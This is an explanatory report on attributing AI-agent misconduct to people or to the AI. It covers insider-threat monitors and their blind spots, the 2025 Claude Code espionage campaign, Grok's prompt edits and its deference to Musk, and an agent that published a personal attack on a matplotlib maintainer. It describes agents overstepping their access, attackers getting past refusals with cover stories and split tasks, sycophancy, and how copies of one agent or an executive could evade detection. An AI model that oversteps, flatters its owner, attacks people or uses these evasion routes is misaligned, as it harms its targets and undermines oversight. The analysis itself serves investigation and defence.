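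An AI can also leave evidence that a person can't, because many instances of the same model may be running at once. If instances working for unrelated companies all start copying restricted files, one employee's instructions can't explain it. The model's developer could still be responsible, since a secret loyalty added in training could show up in every instance. The same behavior across instances within one company is weaker evidence, because they may share a system prompt that someone has changed.

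Detection methods designed for people can discard evidence that many AI agents are misbehaving in the same way. Facade discards similar acts by several employees with similar colleagues, on the grounds that the acts probably have a shared business reason and that corrupting several people is harder than corrupting one. But a single flaw could affect hundreds of AI agents. If those agents were using employees' accounts and copied the same files on the same night, the filter would treat the copying as ordinary teamwork. Comparing an agent with its peers has the same weakness when the peers are copies of it.

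Investigators can also rerun a model in the same situation, which is impossible with a person. They can read the reasoning it wrote at the time, although that reasoning may not be accurate and ordinary security software doesn't collect it. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at Uber that records the user's prompts and the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a work ticket, and the agent reads secret login keys and contacts an outside server. The mismatch suggests that the user didn't order this, but it doesn't show that the agent acted for its own reasons, because an outsider might have hidden instructions in the ticket.

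### An account copies restricted files at 3 a.m.

Suppose an employee's account copies several hundred restricted files at 3 a.m. The hour is weak evidence, because people work late and agents run all night. An investigator would start with innocent explanations, such as a scheduled backup, a deadline or a trip to another time zone, and also check whether an outsider had stolen the password. If none of these fits, either the employee copied the files, the employee told an agent to do it, or an agent used the employee's credentials on its own initiative.

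| What to check | Employee copied the files | Employee told an agent to | Agent acted on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes and screen recordings | Activity at 3 a.m. | Typing when the employee gave the order, perhaps hours earlier | Nothing connected with the files |
| Program that opened the files | One the employee was using | The agent's | The agent's |
| Prompts and scheduled tasks | Nothing relevant | A request for the files | A task that didn't call for them |
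| Source of the agent's credentials | Not applicable | Usually the employee | Often a saved password or open session it found |
| Destination of the copies | Often a USB drive or personal email | Wherever the employee wanted them | Often a folder the agent was using for its task |
| Employee's next steps | Uses or hides the files | Uses or hides the files | Seems unaware, or reports the copying |
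| Other copies of the same agent | Behaving normally | Behaving normally | May be doing the same thing |

Investigators can quickly tell whether an agent was involved by checking the keystrokes and which program opened the files. These checks also help if the employee is trying to blame the agent, for instance by starting a harmless agent session and copying the files by hand while it runs. Gardner and colleagues warn that intruders sometimes use other people's accounts to frame them, so investigators should never rely on a username alone. They suggest comparing remote-access logs with network addresses and phone records.

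Neither check shows whether the employee wanted the agent to copy the files. The prompts are the best evidence of that, if they survive. Uber's monitor collects them hourly from files on the employee's own laptop, so an employee or an agent with enough access might be able to delete a prompt first. A tamper-resistant log would make this harder. Prompts can also be ambiguous. If the employee wrote "finish the pricing comparison tonight, whatever it takes", and the restricted files contained the prices, the employee may have been careless or may have wanted an excuse. What happened to the copies would then be better evidence. If the employee opened them the next morning and sent them to a competitor, that would be strong evidence of intent, even though the prompt never mentioned them.

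### Rare events and false alarms

These checks take hours, and most alerts are false alarms. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on a detection system, because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity. In an example from Kantchelian and colleagues, a company that logs 10 million events a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them gets 10,000 false alerts a day.

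The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the same problem for lie detectors. It uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, and assumes a test more accurate than the evidence supports.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
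| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 4.9% |

On the strict setting, failing the test is a stronger signal than the executive's signed change in the earlier example, but a person who fails still has only about a 5% chance of being a spy. This is because a security team screening everyone starts at about 1 in 1,000, whereas the earlier example started at even odds because something had already gone wrong. The strict setting also misses eight of the ten spies.

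Modern detection software faces the same trade-off. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), baselines found 89% of the insiders in a widely used set of simulated office records, with 291 false alarms a day. Combining several signals cut the false alarms to between 1.5 and 5 a day but found only half the insiders. Detection would probably be harder in real offices, since Kantchelian and colleagues say the simulated employees in this dataset are too predictable. In the 2026 paper's own tests, baselines caught 57% of attacks involving people's accounts but only 38% of those involving non-human ones, a discouraging result for using the method on AI agents.

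A single accuracy score can hide how often a detector flags innocent cases. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models as insider-threat detectors and found that two of them had the same overall score, although one wrongly flagged 2.1% of innocent cases and the other 81.3%.

Uber's monitor does better, at least on the alerts it sends to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% to be real problems, 17% to be real but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers, and 49% to be false. The false share is this low partly because the most common real problem, an exposed password or key, happens fairly often. Attempts to seize power would be far rarer, so a much larger share of alerts about them would be false.

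Base rates also affect whether investigators should first suspect the employee or the agent. Suppose a company has 50 incidents of agents overstepping for every employee who uses an agent to steal. Evidence ten times as likely in a theft as in an overstepping incident would still leave odds of 5 to 1 that the agent had acted alone. That conclusion would be sensible for most incidents, but it would also help a plotter, whose agents could be mistaken for malfunctioning ones.

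### When the insider runs the organisation

Baselines work worst for the people at the top. A chief executive has no peers in the same job to be compared with, and can usually claim a business reason to see almost anything. A chief executive can also change what counts as normal, for example by assigning a group of agents to a private project. Access to the project's files then becomes part of the agents' job, and after a few weeks the baseline will include it.

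Kantchelian and colleagues consider a version of this in which an attacker schedules meetings with a team to look like someone who works with it. They expect such meetings to attract attention because other staff would see them. But nobody would be surprised if a chief executive asked to meet the security team or the people who train the company's models.

Senior leaders also control the investigators. The National Insider Threat Task Force expects the head of each agency to approve the insider-threat programme and its budget, and programme staff may have to ask the agency head for especially sensitive records. The Task Force's guide recommends some independence from the IT department, so that staff can monitor system administrators, and describes agencies where supervisors or outsiders review the analysts' own work. These measures protect well against a rogue administrator or analyst, but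 they don't help much if the agency head is the threat.

Senior insiders have exploited this kind of trust without AI. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who wrote cheques to himself, entered the names of regular suppliers in the accounts, and altered the bank statements to match. Pistillo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave secrets to a hostile state while he had authorised access to the bureau's counterintelligence data.

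The absence of any alert about an executive is therefore very weak evidence of innocence. Suppose the monitoring system would catch only one scheming executive in twenty and never flags an honest one. The absence of an alert would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which barely changes the odds that the executive is scheming. The system might be more likely to flag an employee who copies restricted files at 3 a.m. to show a regulator what the executive is doing. The Task Force tells agencies to protect whistleblowers when they respond to alerts, but a scheming executive would have a strong motive to call the whistleblower a thief.

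Gardner and colleagues recommend dividing important tasks so that no one can complete them alone, for instance by requiring two people to approve a change. Against senior staff, this works better than comparing behaviour with a baseline, because no one has to notice anything unusual. But the second person must be able to refuse. If the second approver is an AI agent that takes orders from the executive, the log will show two approvals even though only one person made the decision.

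## The 2025 espionage campaign that people ran through Claude

People can also direct AI agents against organisations where they have no authority. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation in which people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. MITRE, which catalogues attacks, more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus".

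The campaign was espionage, not an attempt to seize power, but it is a useful case because the AI did most of the work while people were clearly in charge.

### Hours of AI work, minutes of human work

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A person began by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up its findings for a person to review. People approved the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

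In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If all thirty targets had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 of these decisions. Most of the attacks failed, so the real number was probably lower, but investigators still had many chances to find a message from a person.

The speed of the campaign shows that software was carrying out the steps, but not whether a person was directing it. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) Someone who saw only this activity could easily have concluded that nobody was directing it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI acting alone always works this fast, and that four in five human-directed campaigns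 now do too. The speed then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for human direction, which would lower a 50% chance of human direction to 44%. The ratio gets closer to 1 as more attackers hand their work to agents. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 looked similar from outside, although it had no human attacker.

### What pointed to people

Four kinds of evidence showed that people were in charge, and a victim could see very little of it.

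| Evidence | What Anthropic could see | What one victim could see |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Which accounts ran the agents | Nothing |
| Choice of targets | The targets that people entered | Only that it was a target itself |
| False claims about the purpose | The messages containing them | Nothing |
| Approvals | The messages before each escalation | At most a pause before the activity changed |

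The attackers' false claims are probably the best evidence that people directed the campaign. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. In a loss of control, one would expect the AI to mislead the people responsible for it, or at least to act without them. Here people misled the AI, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work. Someone who invents a cover story to get an intrusion done presumably wants the intrusion. Genuine security testers give agents similar tasks, so an investigator would also have to ask the target whether it had hired any.

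This signal appears only if the model would otherwise refuse. An attacker whose model rarely refuses has no reason to lie to it, and neither does an executive whose model is secretly loyal to them.

The approvals are stronger evidence here than a careless executive's signature would be, because the people who gave them had also picked the victims and made up the cover story. They also had to stay involved to check the results, since Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. With more reliable models, attackers would have less reason to check, so investigators would have fewer of their messages to find.

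Even the provider sees only text arriving from an account. An AI that controlled an account could pose as a person while it named a target, told other agents a cover story and approved their requests. It would have little reason to do so unless it wanted a human to take the blame. Human attackers could more easily make it look as if the AI was acting on its own, by having a script send the approvals.

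Anthropic had this evidence because the attackers used its service. Victims could reconstruct part of the target list by sharing information with each other, but they couldn't recover the cover story or the approvals without Anthropic's help.

### Doubts about the report

Many security researchers were unimpressed. The Stack quoted a consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that they could look for in their own logs. The consultant also wanted some hint of how Anthropic had identified the group. When a US senator expressed alarm about the case, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

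Others doubted the AI had done so much by itself. In an Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, one critic asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The article also compared the AI to automated hacking tools that have existed for decades, and noted the low success rate. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human contribution.

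Anthropic agreed that people had done a lot of the work. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that both Anthropic staff and outside experts said effective attacks of this kind still need skilled humans. According to Lawfare, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework that ran the agents had been the hardest part and was "human intensive". He thought that once it existed, one person could do the work of about ten. The 80 to 90% figure refers to tactical work during the campaign, so it may understate how much people did beforehand.

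The missing evidence matters most for deciding *which* people were responsible. Outsiders can't check the attribution to China or the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which Anthropic based on request volumes and patterns of activity without publishing the calculation. But if the sceptics are right that Claude was less autonomous than Anthropic said, people did more of the work, which makes human direction more certain. Almost all the evidence that people were in charge comes from Anthropic, so only someone who distrusted the company's whole account would have reason to doubt it.

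### How much people still decided in 2026

In later campaigns, people often left more of the work to their agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and gives technical indicators for several of them. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an agent on the Chinese model DeepSeek. In November, Google found an operation in which no human took part in any stage of the intrusion, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

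| Campaign | What people did | What ran without them |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic, 2025) | Chose targets and made four to six critical decisions per campaign | Most of the work between those decisions |
| Russian espionage group (Anthropic, 2026) | Chose each target and revised the agents' instructions | Rebuilding malware that security products had detected, and renewing stolen access |
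| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha (Anthropic, 2026) | Developed the system, used its results and joined in some intrusions | Research into software flaws, and thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule |
| Attacker using DeepSeek (Unit 42, 2026) | Set the first task, in the one session recovered | Choosing what software to attack, finding targets and trying to break in |
| Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026) | Supplied the access keys the system needed | Everything from finding a flaw to exploiting it |

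In the most automated cases, people therefore make fewer decisions, and in some they make none during the intrusion itself. But Anthropic found that people still usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report, a person directed every step. In the case Unit 42 studied, the agent's attempts all failed, while the attacker, working manually, got data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven other systems.

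Large operations also take fewer people to run. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used twelve agents to target organisations in eleven countries. ITPro reported in September 2026 that a criminal had used a simple prompt and prepared instruction files to plan and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an attack. For the same reason, an investigator who finds a skilled, wide-ranging operation and no team of hackers shouldn't infer that an AI was acting alone.

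Accounts have also become less useful as evidence. One French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys to AI services, and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. An investigator who relied on the account name would have accused an innocent customer.

An investigator who looks only at what the agents were after can be just as misled about motive. One group in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The group had previously stolen data from another victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, which suggests they were ordinary criminals. Without that history, the attacks could easily look like an AI seeking resources for itself.

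### One instruction and no further orders

Unit 42 recovered a log of the DeepSeek agent at work on 7 May 2026. The log contained the operator's first task and no later input. The agent tried to exploit one software product, failed, and judged that the product wasn't worth more effort. It then surveyed ten families of products, picked a more widely used one and started checking possible victims. Anyone who had only the second half of the log would have seen an agent choosing its own targets.

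The attacker was identifiable from the material around that session. In response to a chat command, the agent had started a file server in the attacker's home directory. The server accidentally exposed access keys, target lists, the history of typed commands, custom instructions for attacks, and a tool for getting models to ignore their safeguards. OpenAI had separately disabled an account that it believed was linked to the campaign, after its models refused requests and the attempts continued.

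If a person gives an agent one instruction and leaves, that instruction and the person's preparations are the most important evidence. An investigator can compare what the person asked for with what the agent did. If someone installs attack tools and tells an agent to find vulnerable companies, the break-ins carry out that person's plan, even if the agent picks every victim. But if someone asks for a sales report and the agent breaks into a competitor's systems to get the figures, the request is not evidence of a plot. A vague request, like the employee's order to finish the pricing comparison "whatever it takes", could fit either case.

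The first instruction is also easy to lose. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of recovering each message from a person, independently of the others. They will miss every message about 3% of the time if the attacker sends five, and half the time if the attacker sends only one. If an AI acting alone never leaves such messages, the likelihood ratio of human direction to an AI acting alone, given that none are found, is 0.03 with five messages and 0.5 with one. Starting from even odds, investigators who find none would put the chance of human direction at 3% in the first case and 33% in the second. Real attackers tend to delete whole logs rather than single messages, so investigators may miss all five messages much more than 3% of the time.

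Google's November case shows how little evidence an attack can leave about who directed it. According to Otto, the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, including instructions in a configuration file to enter access keys there and not in a chat. These instructions suggest that their writer expected a person to set up the system. The language of the comments is weaker evidence, because a human or an AI could write them in Russian to mislead investigators. Neither clue shows who decided to attack French media, entertainment and education websites. The system also ran partly on models hosted on local machines, so no AI provider would have a complete record of the instructions.

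The person behind an intrusion may still come back for the results. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams for longer-term spying. An investigator who finds an intrusion early could watch where the stolen data goes and who opens it. Collection alone would not show whether a person was directing the intrusion, since the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report had scheduled jobs that copied victims' files with nobody present. What someone did with the files next would be better evidence, but it might come months later.

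## Grok in 2025: a changed instruction and an unplanned deference to Elon Musk

When a chatbot's answers suddenly change, the public usually sees only the answers. Two episodes in 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that has its own app and replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa after someone changed its system prompt. In July, a new version was found to look up Musk's opinions before giving its own, apparently without being instructed to.

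In both cases, people outside xAI had to work out from very little evidence whether someone had deliberately introduced the behaviour. Nobody seized power in either case, and Musk already controlled the company.

### Unauthorised edits in February and May

xAI had already had a similar problem in February 2025, when users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could read it because xAI did not hide the prompt. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

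Musk benefited from the edit, so anyone who started by asking who benefited would have suspected him. If Babuschkin was right, though, the employee had acted alone, without an order from Musk. xAI didn't name the employee or publish a record of the change, but outsiders had the exact wording.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO Max with replies about white genocide. The replies then stopped, and someone deleted many of them. Late on Thursday, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's code review.

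xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not publish the added text, say who had added it or explain how that person had avoided the review. Since it could time the edit to within minutes, it presumably had a change history that named the account responsible. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* quotes a version of the instruction that Grok gave users, which told Grok to express the view "even if the query is unrelated". That fits the behaviour, but a chatbot can easily invent a plausible instruction when asked to explain strange replies. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media suspected the prompt because editing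 it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's answers if you don't care about side effects, which is a better reason than Grok's own account.

Many people doubted that another rogue employee was to blame. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reports that sceptics asked why xAI had so many rogue employees and pointed to the politics of Musk, its South African-born owner. Platformer notes that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans. This is weak evidence that he ordered the edit, because an employee who knew his views might have expected him to like it. No public evidence ties him to the change. But the word "unauthorized" doesn't reveal the rank of the person responsible, since a senior manager can bypass a review too.

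### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering contested questions. Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes buying a subscription to check this and seeing it happen on the first try. Willison, an independent AI researcher, asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's visible reasoning began by noting that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel".

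Willison looked for an instruction that would explain the search. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt's instruction for controversial questions was to find sources representing all sides.

The wording of the question mattered. When Willison asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok ignored the demand for a one-word answer and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides. Willison reports no search for Musk's views in that run. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok looked for them when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Another user asked about Israel and Palestine and saw Grok search for its own past statements instead, then answer "Palestine".

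Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it often checked Musk's opinion when asked for its own. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, xAI had promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment in the prompt. It published no tests or training records to support its explanation.

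### Onset, scope and removing a line

| Signal | May: "white genocide" | July: searching for Musk's views |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Sudden, with no new model | Arrived with a new model |
| Scope | One topic, in replies to unrelated questions | Many contested topics, mainly when asked for Grok's own opinion |
| Effect of removing a prompt line | Replies stopped after xAI reversed the change | No relevant line to remove |
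| Author in the change history | Not disclosed | No responsible edit known |

The sudden onset in May is good evidence that someone or something had edited Grok's instructions or settings, because a model's behaviour doesn't normally change that much overnight. It doesn't prove that a person made the edit, since an AI agent with permission to change code could do it too. xAI's promise to stop *employees* from bypassing review suggests that it had traced the edit to a person. The timing in July was much less useful, because a new model can behave differently whether or not anyone intended it.

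The May replies raised one subject everywhere, which also points to deliberate action. An instruction to do so would produce this pattern, and it is hard to see how ordinary training would. People could also produce it by altering the model itself. Platformer compares the episode to an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened the parts of Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. People had chosen that subject too. A fixation on one topic would therefore suggest human involvement even if the prompt contained no such instruction, though a careful plotter would avoid one so obvious.

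Removing an instruction while keeping the model the same is a more direct test. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that instruction. Outsiders couldn't do this for the May episode because they didn't have the instruction. xAI says it did something similar after 8 July, when the version of Grok on X made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". It traced the problem to three instructions, one of which was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

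That sentence was missing from the prompts on GitHub, which xAI was copying there by hand. Willison had searched the published version, so he wrongly suspected two other lines, including one that allowed "politically incorrect" claims. This happened less than two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts.

Even a successful removal test can miss part of the cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt doesn't make other companies' models racist. An investigator could test this by giving the same instructions to another model. If that model behaves normally, something in Grok's training probably made Grok susceptible. In a real plot, someone might train a model to respond to a harmless-looking phrase in its prompt. Removing the phrase would then make the prompt look like the whole cause.

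An investigator learns even less from an added instruction. xAI's new line about independent analysis might stop Grok from searching for Musk's views whether Grok had inferred on its own that they mattered or someone had trained it to consult them.

Outsiders with old prompts and access to the model can do some of these tests themselves. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Times reporters ran Grok with xAI's prompts from different times and asked it 41 political questions. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved left, according to the Times' findings quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without xAI's editorial instructions was much more neutral, which suggests that the prompts caused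 much of the slant.

Musk was open about wanting some of these changes. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer changed to low fertility rates. Human direction is obvious in that case. But if xAI regularly edited the prompt for political reasons, finding a political instruction in it wouldn't show that anyone had broken the rules. An investigator would need the record of who approved it.

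### Planted or inferred

The published explanation for Grok 4's searches is that nobody planned them, but they looked like the work of someone who wanted the model to favour Musk. They gave extra weight to the opinions of Musk, who owned the company, and no visible instruction explained why. As part of its case for taking secret loyalties seriously, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views. Grok's searches, however, were openly visible.

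Grok's deference to Musk is weak evidence that someone deliberately trained it to defer to him. A model left to infer whose opinion matters is much more likely to pick a famous owner than an employee who rarely appears in its training data. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model deliberately trained to defer to someone at xAI would always defer to Musk, and that a model left to infer would pick him 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Deference to an obscure engineer would be far more suspicious. If instead 5% of deliberately trained models would defer to that engineer, compared with 0.1% of models left to infer, the ratio would be 50.

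The effect of the wording favours xAI's explanation. A model trying to work out what it is supposed to believe would react to the word "you". Someone who wanted Grok to spread Musk's opinions would have little reason to make it stop consulting them when a user asks what "one" should think, because the answer could influence the user just as much. Loyalty to Musk also wouldn't explain two similar searches. One user's Grok searched for its own past statements. According to xAI, Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for it, the model searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme.

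But this evidence comes from only a few runs, and the same question can produce different results. If Grok searched for Musk's views half the time regardless of wording, one run of each question would show Willison's contrast 25% of the time. Ten runs of the "one" question with no such search would be much more convincing, because at that same rate the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

The truth could also lie in between. People who rated Grok's answers during training might have preferred ones they thought Musk would like, without anyone planning for Grok to look up his views. Grok could then have learned to please Musk and searched for his views to do so. There is no public evidence that this happened, but xAI's statement doesn't rule it out.

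Several tests could help distinguish xAI's explanation from deliberate training.

| Test | If Grok inferred that Musk's view mattered | If someone trained it to defer to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Grok that a different company and owner built it | It often looks up the new owner | It still looks up Musk |
| Ask for advice that affects Musk's businesses, without asking for Grok's opinion | Usually no special treatment | May favour his businesses |
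| Test copies saved during training | The searches appear as Grok learns to reason and use search | They appear after a particular set of examples |
| Inspect the training data and scoring rules | Nothing specifically rewards deference to Musk | Some examples or scores reward it |

Outsiders could try the first two. Neither Willison nor The Decoder reports telling Grok that it had a different owner, and the result might be hard to interpret, because training could have linked Grok to Musk so strongly that the statement would have no effect. Developers who use Grok 4 through its API also can't see its reasoning, so they would have to judge mostly from the answers.

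The last two tests need files that only xAI has. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI no points for disclosing basic information about its models and found that AI companies in general revealed little about their training data. Publishing the system prompt couldn't supply the missing information, because xAI itself had attributed part of the problem to the model.

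Outsiders couldn't be sure they had the whole prompt. Willison had relied partly on Grok to repeat it, which seems reasonable because the prompt allowed this. But when users asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, for its prompt, Willison couldn't tell whether it gave them its own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which it might have found by searching the web.

In November 2025, Grok's treatment of Musk became strange again, with claims on X that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that the private chatbot gave a much more sensible answer about James. The published prompts told Grok not to base its responses on Musk's beliefs, and nothing in them clearly explained the praise. The difference between the two versions suggests a cause specific to X, such as an unpublished instruction,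 a differently trained model or the way people there asked questions.

Musk blamed Grok's sycophantic praise of him on "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Users probably did compete to get the silliest answers. But VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* reports that Grok was often far more critical when people substituted Bill Gates or someone else in otherwise identical prompts. If manipulative wording were the only cause, Grok should have praised Gates too. The comparison is therefore evidence that Grok favoured Musk, although it can't show whether anyone intended that.

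### What became of the promises

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that in November 2025 only xAI and Anthropic, out of eight companies, published system prompts for their main models. xAI's collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot that replies on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text xAI adds when other developers use its models.

By mid-2026 xAI seems to have stopped updating its public collection of Grok prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page from a service that tracks software projects, lists the collection as a year old and last changed six months earlier. In spring 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products. xAI may have had no changes to publish, but that would be surprising for a company that edited its prompts several times in July 2025.

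The other two promises, code reviews and monitoring, are harder to check because both take place inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July and reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team. That grade covers much more than control of the prompt, so it doesn't show that the promised checks are missing. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had bought xAI in February, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*.

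Lawfare reported in August 2026 that another of xAI's public records, its AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, also appeared not to have updated any articles since 24 April. If Grok began behaving strangely again, an investigator would want the logs from the system that delivers its prompts, because a public copy can be out of date or missing the relevant line.

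## The agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

Outsiders puzzled by Grok could at least read most of its system prompt, but when a private individual runs an agent, nobody else may know its instructions or even whose agent it is. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, faced this problem in February 2026, when an AI agent published a personal attack on him. An attempt to damage one man's reputation is far from a seizure of power, but it left Shambaugh asking whether a person had ordered it.

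### A rejected contribution

According to Malik's *When AI Fights Back*, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code on 10 February, and a maintainer closed the proposal forty minutes later. The change answered a request labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which the project had set aside for people learning to contribute. The project's policy also requires every change to involve a human who understands the code. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines with little supervision.

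The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. In the first of four posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent searched his past contributions and looked up personal information about him. It then argued, partly from invented details, that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice, to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent later apologised and kept proposing changes to other projects.

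A second post on the agent's blog, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the steps the agent took. It labels one group of commands "Research the target" and uses the heading "Counterattack" for a section on writing and publicising the attack. By this account, everything from the proposed change to the public fight took two hours. The post mentions no order from a human.

### Written, ordered or unprompted

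Some people, including Malik, were certain straight away that no human had told the agent to publish the attack. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could know this "unless we see the prompt". Shambaugh at first thought it "more than likely" that no human had given the order. In his fourth post, written after the operator had come forward, he put odds on three explanations.

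| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the attack, or got a chatbot to write it, and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people often pose as agents |
| A person told the agent to attack, or saw the attack coming and approved it | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward |
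| The agent attacked without anyone telling it to | 75% | Long unbroken activity, fast work, AI-like prose, an apology and no further attacks |

The activity record is the best evidence against the first explanation. Shambaugh found from GitHub timestamps that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand. But the attack came eight hours in, and the public record would look the same if a person had taken a few seconds to order the agent to attack. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence of an autonomous agent, but accepted that it did not show whether the operator had directed the attack.

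He also tried to learn something from the hours when the account was busiest. This didn't work, because the agent was often replying to people, so its busy hours mostly reflected when Americans were online.

The speed of the attack also suggests that a human didn't write it. Shambaugh argues that nobody could have done the research and written two posts of about 1,000 words each so quickly by hand, though somebody using a chatbot might have come close. As in the espionage campaign, speed doesn't show whether a person gave the order.

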